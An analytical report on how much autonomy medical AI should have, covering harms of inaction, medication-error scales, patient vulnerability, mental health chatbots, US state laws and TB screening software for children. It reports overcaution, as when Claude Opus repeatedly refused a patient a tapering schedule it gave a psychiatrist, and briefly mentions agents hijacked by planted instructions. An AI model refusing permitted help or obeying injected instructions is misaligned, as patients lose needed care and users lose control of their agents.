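Inaction can be irreversible, even when a clinician can still act later. In a stroke, doctors can usually give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. They can remove the clot through a catheter up to 24 hours after the first symptoms in selected patients, but brain tissue dies in the meantime. In sepsis, a runaway response to infection, doctors aim to start antibiotics within an hour if the patient is in shock. If an AI system advises a patient with either condition to wait until morning, the patient may miss the only effective treatment. Because the system has prescribed nothing and changed no record, its log contains no action to roll back.

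A scheme based on tools will tend to overlook the harm a system can do without changing any record. Safin and Balta consider an agent that can read but not write viable at high autonomy, because it cannot alter any official record. That is reasonable for their example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings. But a hospital monitor that reads vital signs is also read-only, and it can do lasting harm if it fails to flag sepsis, especially if nurses check less often because they trust it.

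Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, estimated the potential harm of inaction. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and had specialists rate how much good or harm each possible action would do. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Recommendations from individual AI systems could have done so in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or drug. The 37% figure would be too high for patients in general, because a doctor already thought these cases might need action. The figures also reflect specialists' ratings of potential harm, not observed injuries to patients. Even so, a safety check that looked only at what the AI proposed would have missed most of the severe errors.

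Evaluators also miss omissions. In Gringras's alprazolam case, the patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away and ten days of pills remain. Anthropic's Claude Opus declined all five times to give the patient a tapering schedule, although it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription. It gave a schedule every time when the same case was presented as a psychiatrist's question. Someone could correct a refusal like this with one more message, but only before the pills run out.

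Gringras had an AI model score the benchmark's responses using a detailed protocol, and compared the results with those of a simpler AI judge. The judge found no omission harm in 87% of the responses that the protocol had marked as harmful by omission. Two physicians who used the judge's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they did with each other, so the rules seem to be at fault. Gringras wrote all the scenarios alone and chose them to set caution against need, so they are weak evidence of how common such refusals are.

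### Harms that add up or spread

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Each 15 mg dose in the methotrexate case above was a standard amount, but five in a row were toxic. A safeguard that checked each dose separately would have allowed all five. The same could happen if an AI system raised the dose of a blood-pressure drug by a small, permitted step every week.

The obvious answer is to judge each step in light of earlier ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested a software version of this rule, under which an agent that has read data needs approval before any step that could send data out. They replayed recorded runs in which planted instructions had hijacked an agent. Their rule would have stopped all 29 of the harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. It required nine more approvals than the simpler rule over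 1,209 harmless runs. Stopping the 11 additional harmful actions depended on treating web visits as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other settings. A clinical equivalent would compare each dose with everything the patient had taken that week.

A software fault can also affect many patients at once. The New South Wales hospitals reported 11 to 13 methotrexate errors a year, each presumably a separate slip. Suppose instead that a faulty update ordered the drug daily for 5,000 patients, and that four nurses could each phone eight patients an hour. Working eight-hour days from the moment of the fault, they would reach 768 patients in three days, by which time the other 4,232 could have taken three doses. An error that is easy to correct in one patient may be impossible to correct in thousands, because there are more calls to make in the same time. Text messages would go out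 faster, though only some patients would read them in time. Software can also protect many patients at once. Cairns and colleagues suggested an alert in prescribing software for any daily methotrexate order, which would cover every clinic that installed it.

Nothing can make a person forget private information. If an AI agent sends a patient's HIV result to her employer, deleting the message doesn't help once someone has read it. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their least reversible class, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The patient may win compensation or move to another job, but neither would restore her privacy. Holding non-urgent messages for a few minutes before sending them would leave time to cancel a mistaken one, with little inconvenience.

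### Grading harm after the event

Hospitals already use scales that separate temporary from permanent harm. The best known for drug errors is the index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022). It runs from category A, circumstances that could cause an error, to category I, an error that may have contributed to a death. Categories E and F are for temporary harm, with F for patients who needed hospital care. Category G is for permanent harm, and H is for errors after which the patient needed treatment to stay alive. Reviewers can find the right category by answering yes-or-no questions in a flowchart (NCC MERP, 2001).

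NCC MERP explains that its index classifies errors by the severity of the outcome, which limits its use for judging an action. The methotrexate order would be a B if a pharmacist stopped it, a D if the patient took three doses and needed only blood tests, an F if she spent a week in hospital and an I if she died. The mistake is the same in each case, and the letter depends on how soon someone noticed it and how her body responded. The letters also don't rank harms by permanence. An insulin overdose that requires resuscitation is an H even if the patient recovers fully, one category more severe than an error that causes permanent kidney damage.

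The index counts errors of omission and specifies that they reach the patient. But it covers only medication errors, so it excludes a wrong discharge or a missed cancer, and it has no category for how much time was left when someone caught the error.

Incident reports like these might still help to estimate the chance of timely correction, which the expected-harm comparison needs. In New South Wales, someone caught 63 of the 67 reported errors (94%) in under three days. That figure could be much too high, because the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A health system would do better to use the index to compare periods, such as before and after it lets an AI system renew prescriptions, provided that staff look equally hard for errors in both.

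The windows in this table are rough and assume a typical adult. They can be much shorter in a frail patient.

| Action or omission | Correction window | Who would notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate ordered daily, not yet dispensed | Until the pharmacy dispenses it | Pharmacist, or the prescriber on a second look |
| Methotrexate taken daily | Days; three doses have killed | Pharmacist, or a patient who reports mouth ulcers |
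| Too much rapid-acting insulin | Minutes to hours | Patient if awake and clear-headed, relative, sensor alarm |
| Blood-pressure dose too high | Days to weeks, unless the patient falls | Patient who feels dizzy or uses a home monitor; a blood test for silent effects |
| Anticoagulant dose too high | Hours to days, until a serious bleed | Clinician who checks a blood test, or a patient who sees bruises |
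| Anticoagulant dose too low | Until a clot forms, which is unpredictable | Clinician who checks a blood test; otherwise often nobody |
| Long-term alprazolam stopped suddenly | Hours to days | Patient or pharmacist |
| Wrong discharge | Hours to days, depending on the illness | Patient or relative |
| Cancer missed on a scan | Months to years | Second reader; otherwise nobody until symptoms or the next scan |
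| Stroke left untreated | About 4.5 hours for clot-dissolving drugs, up to 24 for clot removal in some patients | Relative, bystander or triage staff |
| Sepsis left untreated | Hours, and about one hour in shock | Nurse or relative |
| Private information sent to an outsider | Until the recipient opens it | Recipient, and the patient perhaps much later |

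## Who is vulnerable, and why would AI be given less autonomy with them?

A health system that wants to give AI less autonomy with vulnerable patients must first decide who those patients are. Research ethics has dealt with that problem for nearly 50 years and offers two approaches. One is to list vulnerable groups, and the other is to ask what makes a particular person vulnerable in a particular situation.

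### From lists to layers

In the late 1970s, a US national commission wrote *The Belmont Report*, which gave an influential early list of vulnerable groups: racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. Researchers had often used people from these groups as subjects because they were available and easy to manipulate. In the Tuskegee study, for instance, researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men with syphilis so they could keep observing the disease.

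The commission wrote that the amount of protection for people on its list should depend on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit, and that any judgement that a person lacks autonomy should be reviewed from time to time. By that standard, a clinician might need to approve some AI actions for a patient but not others, and which actions need approval might change over time.

Later guidelines moved away from lists of vulnerable groups. *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) traces this change in the World Medical Association's principles for medical research. The principles named five vulnerable groups in 2000 and none in 2013. The 2024 version refers to people in "a situation of more vulnerability", which may be fixed or change, and requires researchers to weigh the harm of leaving them out of research.

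One definition from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes research guidelines, equates vulnerability with a substantial incapacity to protect one's own interests (quoted in *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics*). CIOMS (2016), in *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, recognises that people can also be vulnerable because their circumstances make others less likely to look out for them. This matters for AI because correcting an error often depends on a relative or nurse noticing it. The 2016 guidelines also avoid treating whole classes of people as vulnerable. Pregnant women, for example, do not count as vulnerable simply because they are pregnant, although risks to the fetus may call for protection.

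Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, reviewed 79 policy documents and found that they tend to name vulnerable groups without defining vulnerability, and to tie vulnerability to informed consent. According to the review, ethics committees still prefer lists of groups because lists are simpler to use. But a definition based on consent would miss a clear-headed patient with kidney failure, who may understand an AI prescribing system well and still be badly hurt by a small overdose.

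The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed replacing the label with *layers* of vulnerability, which a person can gain or lose one at a time. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* describes her example of a woman who is not inherently vulnerable but becomes so in a country that restricts reproductive rights. Poverty and illiteracy would add further layers. People who might not seem vulnerable can also have layers. Luna and Vanderpoel, in *Not the usual suspects*, identified several in middle-class pregnant women in Latin America.

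*Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2018) sets out a procedure for identifying a person's layers of vulnerability and then ranking them. The ranking depends on how serious and how probable each harm is, according to *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities*, which applies the procedure to research with Kenyan adolescents who have HIV. Layers that set off others, which Luna calls cascading, are among the most urgent. The Kenyan research also showed that some sources of vulnerability become clear only after a study has begun, so a single assessment at the start may not be enough.

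*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) sorts vulnerability by its source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people, and it varies with age and health. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances. A flood may make an insured family in a rich country vulnerable for a few weeks and a family in a poor country vulnerable permanently. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abuse, injustice or a protective policy that backfires. A ban on AI prescribing for older patients, for example, might backfire if it left them with no treatment.

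Rogers and colleagues offered these kinds to make Luna's layers more specific, but Luna rejects taxonomies for this purpose. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a paper on the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, gives one reason. A committee using a taxonomy may tick off the categories and overlook how different sources of vulnerability interact.

### One patient, two answers

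Suppose Ruth is 78, a retired pharmacist who takes an ACE inhibitor, a common drug for high blood pressure. An AI system adjusts her dose, and a clinician reviews the changes each week. Many lists of vulnerable groups include the elderly, so a clinic that used such a list would require prior approval for every change to Ruth's dose. But Ruth has few layers of vulnerability. She understands the drug, checks her pressure every morning and lives with her daughter, who would notice if something was wrong. A clinic that looked for these layers might reasonably let the AI change her dose before a clinician reviews it.

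In August Ruth catches a stomach infection while her daughter is away. She vomits for two days, becomes dehydrated and a little confused, and stops checking her blood pressure. An ACE inhibitor can damage a dehydrated patient's kidneys without causing symptoms. The AI's latest readings are from last week and were slightly high, so it is about to raise the dose.

In July, Ruth's vulnerability was what Rogers and colleagues call *dispositional*, meaning that circumstances could bring it out, and it has now become *occurrent*. Her layers of vulnerability also cascade, because the infection causes the confusion and the confusion hides the kidney injury. The layered account now supports stopping the AI and phoning her. Once she recovers and her daughter returns, it supports giving the AI back its former autonomy.

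The list would have required approval in both months. In July, approval would have served little purpose, and in August, the list would have stopped the AI only because Ruth is old. It would not protect her 50-year-old neighbour, who has the same infection and the same drug. However, the layered account protects Ruth only if the system receives the information that she is ill. A clinic that has no way to find that out would do better with the list.

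### Do labels stereotype people?

Calling a group vulnerable can harm its members. As Rogers and colleagues explain, the label can suggest that everyone in the group is unable to make decisions, and so seem to justify overriding their choices. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* adds that the label is hard to remove, can worsen stigma and often leads to exclusion. For example, a man with an old psychiatric diagnosis might be unable to get an acne cream from an AI service, even if he has been well for 20 years.

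Defenders of the layered account reply that they treat vulnerability as part of a person's situation, so it ends when the situation changes. Rogers and colleagues also argue that protection should support people's capacity to act for themselves. The philosopher Robert Goodin holds that the more a person's interests depend on someone else's choices, the greater that other person's duty to protect them. Rogers and colleagues accept much of this but object that a duty only to protect can lead to paternalism. On their view, a clinic should ask Ruth whether she wants a clinician to approve her doses before deciding for her.

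The reply is persuasive in principle, but applying it requires a lot of information about each patient. An ethics committee can require protections only for a project as a whole, as CIOMS notes, whereas software could check each patient's circumstances before each action. In that respect, layers may suit AI better than research. But few medical records show whether a patient is lonely or struggles to read. If an AI system guessed these things from a postcode or spelling mistakes, it would bring back the stereotypes in a form that patients could not see or challenge.

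A health system can avoid some of that guessing by relying on facts directly relevant to the action, such as a recent kidney test or whether the patient lives alone. Utah's Legion pilot escalates cases when the patient is pregnant, which is defensible because some psychiatric drugs can affect a fetus. The rule therefore need not imply that pregnant women are poor judges of their own interests.

### Four ways vulnerability can raise expected harm

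Vulnerability could justify less AI autonomy for four reasons. The AI may make more errors with vulnerable patients, or the same error may hurt them more. They may be less able to notice or contest an error. They may also depend on the system, or be easily swayed by it.

These reasons affect different parts of the expected-harm comparison. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 2% of the time, someone corrects 95% of the errors in time, and requiring approval adds 0.2 units of harm per action. The table shows how the comparison changes if one or two of those values are different for a vulnerable patient.

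| What differs for the vulnerable patient | Approval saves | Worth a cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | No |
| Errors are twice as likely | 0.12 | No |
| An uncorrected error does twice the harm | 0.11 | No |
| Both of the above | 0.22 | Yes |
| Someone corrects only 70% of errors in time | 0.31 | Yes |

Two layers of vulnerability together can justify requiring clinician approval when neither does alone. A checklist that considers each characteristic separately would miss this. In this example, a moderate fall in the chance that an error is corrected matters more than a doubling of the error rate. The results assume that clinicians still catch half the errors. If they too have little experience with such patients, approval will prevent less harm.

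The best safeguard depends on the reason for limiting the AI's autonomy. If Ruth cannot notice an error, a phone call the next day may be enough. If the AI performs badly with patients like her, the developer needs to test and improve the system.

An AI system may make more errors with people who seldom appear in its training data, or whom that data describes with prejudice. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and varied only the description of the patient's social group. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQ patients six or seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. Since nothing else varied, the descriptions must have caused these differences. The study does not show whether scarce data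 or prejudice in the data was responsible.

The way patients write can have a similar effect. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) added typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain or emotional wording to patients' messages, which made language models roughly 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. People who are frightened or writing in a second language may well write such messages, and a system that wrongly told them to stay at home would be making an error of omission.

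**Worse consequences.** The same kind of error can do more damage in some patients, and the clearest evidence comes from drug safety data. In a 2016 study in *JAMA*, Shehab and colleagues estimated that US hospitals admitted about 44% of people aged 65 or over who came to an emergency department with harm from a medicine, compared with 27% of such patients of all ages. The gap is partly because older people are more likely to take dangerous drugs, such as anticoagulants, so the figures overstate the effect of age itself.

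An AI system's advice can also be harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, after users reported that it had recommended counting and cutting calories. That is common advice for people who want to lose weight, as NPR reported at the time, but it can reinforce the illness in someone with anorexia. A test of whether the advice was accurate for the average adult could have missed the problem.

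**Less chance of noticing.** Even healthy adults find it hard to use an AI system's medical advice well. In a randomised study first released in 2025, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others overlooked a correct suggestion.

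If a healthy adult can overlook a good suggestion from an AI, a patient with delirium or dementia will probably be no better at rejecting a bad one. Bean and colleagues did not test this, because they recruited members of the general public and gave them invented problems. The argument for extra protection therefore depends more on what doctors know about dementia than on experiments with AI.

**Dependence and influence.** *AI-driven healthcare*, a 2026 article, warns that some health AI may foster dependency and that children may be less able to judge the AI, but it offers no measurements of its own. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI measured dependence in a four-week study that randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other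 people. Those who trusted it more, or who became attached to people more easily, tended to become more dependent.

Participants chose how long to talk, however, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. If dependence does develop, it raises expected harm because the patient asks for more answers and is less likely to question a bad one. Goodin warns that exploitation is easiest when one party controls something the other needs and can't get elsewhere, and a company whose chatbot is a lonely patient's only confidant has that kind of control.

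To show that vulnerability itself makes AI more dangerous, researchers would need to use the same system with vulnerable and other patients and compare the harm to each group. Few studies do this. Omar and colleagues came close by changing only the description of the patient, but they measured recommendations on invented or past cases, and no patient received the recommended care. The four reasons are therefore plausible to different degrees, and nobody can yet reliably quantify the rows of the table.

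### Mental health chatbots

A therapy chatbot has considerable autonomy even if it cannot prescribe anything or change a record. Each reply reaches the user at once, with no chance for a clinician to approve it. Most replies do little harm if they are poor, and the next message can correct them. But when a user is planning suicide, the correction window may be minutes, and the chatbot may be the only one who knows. ("Knows" here means only that the user has typed it.)

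Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested such a system in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They developed the chatbot, Therabot, at Dartmouth College and trained it on expert-written therapy conversations. They recruited 210 US adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist.

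Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points on average with Therabot and by 2.6 points without it. The difference was still there four weeks later. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot. These are large effects, but people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better. The trial cannot show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist or a simpler app.

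The Therabot trial left out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. That was a sensible precaution with an untested system, but it means the results do not apply to the people for whom an error would be worst. Staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

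Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot whose responses were reviewed later, so their results do not show how it would perform without review. The 15 safety concerns also arose among people who had already passed the screening. A company that checked users only at sign-up would miss people who became suicidal a week later. Luna's layers are meant to capture this kind of change.

General-purpose chatbots do not screen their users in this way. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users OpenAI was then reporting. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that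 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the figures could change as its methods improve. The figures aren't evidence that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because about one US adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people. The estimates do show that a rule against using general chatbots with suicidal people would be impossible to apply at sign-up, so the system has to recognise them during the conversation.

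### How well do chatbots handle a crisis?

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues tested whether chatbots' willingness to answer questions about suicide matched the risk of answering. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by how risky a direct answer would be, and the researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. At those levels, refusing to answer could deprive a worried parent of useful information, while answering could help someone end their life.

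A question that seems harmless on its own can also be alarming in context. In a 2025 study of whether language models could replace therapists, Moore and colleagues wrote messages in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges. Some chatbots replied with sympathy about the job and the heights of bridges. The models' replies also showed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression, so the patients who most need a careful reply may be less likely to get one.

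In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tended to fail on them, so 9% would greatly overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. But OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran the test. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such score can be.

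Short tests may also miss failures that develop slowly. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company denies responsibility for his death. It acknowledged that August that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This is worrying because the most dependent users may be among those who talk longest.

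Companies have since replaced all the models in these tests, and newer ones may do better. Another weakness does not depend on the model. When a general chatbot detects a crisis, it usually gives the user a helpline number and the user must make the call, whereas in a clinical service a clinician would take over. A general chatbot's failure rate should therefore include people it correctly identified as being in crisis but who never phoned.

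### State laws on AI therapy

Several US states passed laws on these systems in 2025, with quite different ideas of whom to protect.

| State | Took effect | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers may not sell users' health information |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not claim that an AI system can provide mental health care |
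| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not conduct it |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users, with extra protections for children |

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws bind companies unless a court or legislature sets them aside.

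Illinois bases AI's autonomy in therapy on the activity. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that a licensed professional reviews and approves. AI may not communicate with clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions by itself, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The same rules apply whether the client is a mildly anxious adult or someone with psychosis, so they would bar Therabot from acting as a therapist even for people like those who improved in the trial.

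California bases its duties for companion chatbots partly on the group a user belongs to and partly on the user's situation. If the company knows a user is a child, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The duty to respond to suicidal thoughts applies to users of any age. This second duty is closer to a layered account of vulnerability, but it depends on the chatbot detecting the crisis. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, a figure that excludes any crisis the chatbot missed.

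## Can limiting AI for vulnerable patients leave them worse off?

Keeping an AI system away from vulnerable patients protects them only if the care they get instead is better, and often it isn't. The patients an AI's errors would hurt most, such as a frail person in a remote area or a child in a poor country, may also wait longest to see a clinician or never see one.

In the expected-harm comparison, prior approval prevents more harm when patients are vulnerable, but it also does more harm when they have poor access to care. For the vulnerable patient in the earlier example, approval prevents 0.31 units of harm per action and adds 0.2. If waiting for a clinician also did lasting harm of size 100 to even one such patient in 900, approval would do more harm than good. If no clinician is available at all, the only alternative to the AI is no care.

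This *access argument* depends on the comparator, and people disagree about what the comparator should be.

### Who should get the AI first?

In November 2025 PHTI invited senior people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, universities, investment firms and federal agencies to a workshop in Washington. They discussed AI that adjusts blood-pressure drugs and chatbots that provide therapy.

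Participants wanted each AI system compared with the care local people actually get. PHTI notes that the alternative to a therapy chatbot may be an unskilled therapist, an unvalidated consumer chatbot, or no care. One participant warned that unrealistic standards of evidence could deny care "to the people who need it most".

Participants disagreed about which patients should receive AI care first. Starting with lower-risk patients is safer because their care is simpler and fewer things go wrong, but each of them has less to gain. Patients with greater needs could gain more, and treating them well could save more money, but they face more risk, and using AI in their care requires stronger evidence. Some participants proposed ranking patients by how much the AI would improve on their present care, regardless of how complex their condition is.

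For blood pressure, the workshop prioritized both newly diagnosed patients, who are fairly simple to treat, and underserved patients, for whom the risk may be higher, so it did not settle the dispute. The same problem arose with therapy chatbots. People with mild or moderate symptoms are safer to start with, but the greatest unmet need is among people with severe illness or little access to care.

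In a section heading, PHTI says that developers may test new systems in lower-risk patients first but should extend them quickly to higher-risk ones. That is a sensible compromise, but PHTI says below the heading that views diverged, and it does not report how many people held each view. The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers cannot tell whether a clinician or an investor argued for starting with high-need patients. PHTI's list of those invited does not mention patient groups. The report records the opinions of a selected group, some of whom build or fund such systems.

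Ranking patients by likely improvement fits the expected-harm comparison best, because the ranking depends on what would happen to each patient with and without the AI. But it requires knowing how well the AI works for each patient, and developers often know least about the people they left out of their tests.

### What happened when trials excluded people

Medical research has long protected people by excluding them from studies. Around 1960, the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it, often for morning sickness. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, and it did not reverse that advice until 1993.

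Doctors still had to treat pregnant women who fell ill. In a 2011 review in the *American Journal of Medical Genetics*, Adam, Polifka and Friedman looked at 172 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010. The risk of birth defects was still undetermined for 168 of them.

Children had a similar problem. In the 1950s doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol without knowing that a newborn's liver clears it too slowly. Burns, Hodgman and Cass reported in 1959 on a trial in premature babies at risk of infection. About 60% of those who received chloramphenicol alone died, compared with 19% of those who received no antibiotic. The case shows how badly a treatment that works in adults can fail in children, which is a reason for caution. But it also supports testing treatments in children, because doctors were already giving newborns the drug and it took a trial in babies to reveal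 the harm.

An exclusion can end sooner if someone else collects data on the excluded group. The main trials of the first covid-19 vaccines left out pregnant women, although covid is more dangerous in pregnancy. In December 2020, UK advisers told most pregnant women to wait. They changed the advice in April 2021, after about 90,000 pregnant women in the United States had been vaccinated without safety concerns emerging.

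An age or pregnancy limit on AI can perpetuate itself in the same way. A developer who cannot sell a system for children has little reason to collect their records. Clinics use the system only with adults, so they gather data only from adults. When the developer submits the next version, the regulator again finds too little evidence in children and keeps the limit.

The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because testing a drug in children requires giving it to some of them, whereas software can read a child's X-ray without anyone acting on the result. A ban on using an AI system therefore need not stop anyone from studying it, and if the gap in the data persists, it is largely because nobody has funded the work. Utah's Legion pilot, which refers pregnant patients to a clinician, could still record what the AI would have done and compare that with the clinician's decision. Such a silent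 test can show how often the AI's advice is wrong, though not how staff or families would respond to it.

### Tuberculosis screening, with an age limit of 15

Tuberculosis (TB) programmes often use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that software may read these X-rays "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The software scores each image, and people whose scores are above a threshold get further testing.

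The software has a high level of autonomy, but mainly for negative results. A laboratory test will usually correct a false alarm. If the software scores a sick person too low, no clinician looks at the X-ray, and the person may go home untreated.

According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the advice drew on three independent evaluations of three software products for reading X-rays. The evaluators set each product to catch 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB, then compared its false alarms with those of human readers. The results varied widely between settings, but the ranges for software and humans overlapped so much that WHO's experts saw little difference. The experts also considered that radiologists are scarce in many places and that the people who read X-rays there may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations, so the software might compare better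 in practice. However, a human may notice another lung disease, which the software cannot detect.

WHO graded the recommendation as conditional and the evidence as low-certainty. It kept the recommendation, with the same age limit, in a 2025 guideline. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO announced in June 2025 that six products met its standards for people aged 15 and over, but that it did not yet recommend such software for younger children. The limit was still in place when Palmer, Derks and colleagues published *Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children* in June 2026.

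The age limit reflects a lack of evidence about accuracy in children more than any general judgement about who is vulnerable. WHO's advice covers older adults and people with HIV, even though the software may miss TB in both groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review that had not been peer-reviewed, notes that this may happen because the disease can look unusual on their X-rays.

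For adults, the software has brought screening to people who might otherwise have gone without. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Tondo, an underserved part of Manila, that screened 14,739 people in about a year and found 633 cases of TB. The project screened only people aged 15 and over, so developers will learn nothing about younger children from its X-rays.

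### Would the software help children?

For children with tuberculosis (TB), the existing care that AI would be compared with is poor. Farooq, Sajid and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the gap* that more than a million children under 15 develop TB each year, and that more than half of the cases go undiagnosed or unreported. Untreated TB can be deadly. In a 2017 review in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Jenkins and colleagues estimated that about 44% of children under five with TB died in the era before effective drugs.

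The software also performs much worse in children. Carvalho, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, ran a product called CAD4TB on the X-rays of 179 Brazilian children, 25 of whom had laboratory-confirmed TB. It detected 13 of the 25 (52%) and correctly cleared 86% of the others. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 32% to 72%. The researchers, some of whom work for the product's maker, chose the threshold using the same children, which tends to inflate measured accuracy. They cite a Gambian study in which CAD4TB detected only 19% of cases.

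Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the software is good at ruling out TB, because about 92% of the children it cleared did not have confirmed TB. But 86% of all the children in the study did not have confirmed TB, so clearing every child without looking would have been right nearly as often.

Clinics can also use step-by-step decision charts, recommended by WHO, that help health workers decide whether to treat a child for TB. One chart uses an X-ray and the other needs only symptoms and history. LMU Klinikum, a university hospital in Munich, describes an analysis of both charts in nearly 1,900 children from eleven countries. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 children with suspected TB, assuming that 100 of them have it.

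| Method | Children with TB identified | Children without TB wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 0 | 0 |
| Software (Gambian rates) | 19 | 9 |
| Software (Brazilian rates) | 52 | 123 |
| WHO chart with X-ray | 84 | 441 |
| WHO chart without X-ray | 91 | 621 |

The comparison is rough because these studies included different children and defined TB differently. A false alarm from the software would send a child for more tests, while one from the chart would start a child on months of treatment. Lowering the software's threshold would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms.

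Even so, the table shows that the effect of withholding the software depends heavily on the alternative. If the alternative is no assessment, withholding it could leave dozens of sick children undiagnosed. If a health worker could use a chart instead, relying on the software alone would miss at least 32 more sick children than the chart would. Doctors Without Borders reports in *WHO algorithms could double number of children treated for TB* that the charts can nearly double the number of children who start treatment. A health ministry should therefore compare AI with other improvements it could afford, as well as with present care.

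The software looks better at a different task, judging whether a child's TB is severe. Since 2022 WHO has recommended four months of treatment instead of six for children whose TB is not severe, but only five countries had adopted the shorter course by the end of 2023. One obstacle is a shortage of specialists who can judge severity from an X-ray. Palmer and colleagues tested two products on X-rays from 526 South African children with TB. At a setting that caught 90% of severe cases, one product, qXR, wrongly classed 187 of the 340 non-severe cases as severe.

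Compared with a specialist, the software would give those 187 children two months of unnecessary treatment. Where no specialist is available and every child gets six months, they would have had that treatment anyway, and the software would spare the other 153 children two months of drugs. But 18 children with severe disease might stop treatment too early. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many of them would relapse and how soon someone would notice.

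Better training data would probably help. In a 2023 study, Palmer and others measured how often CAD4TB gave a higher score to a child's X-ray that experts judged consistent with TB than to one they did not. It did so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining it on 445 children's X-rays raised the figure to 72%. WHO's *5.2.1 Computer-aided detection* calls software for children "urgently needed". Progress is slow partly because TB is hard to confirm in children even with laboratory tests, so ending the age limit would not by itself produce good data.

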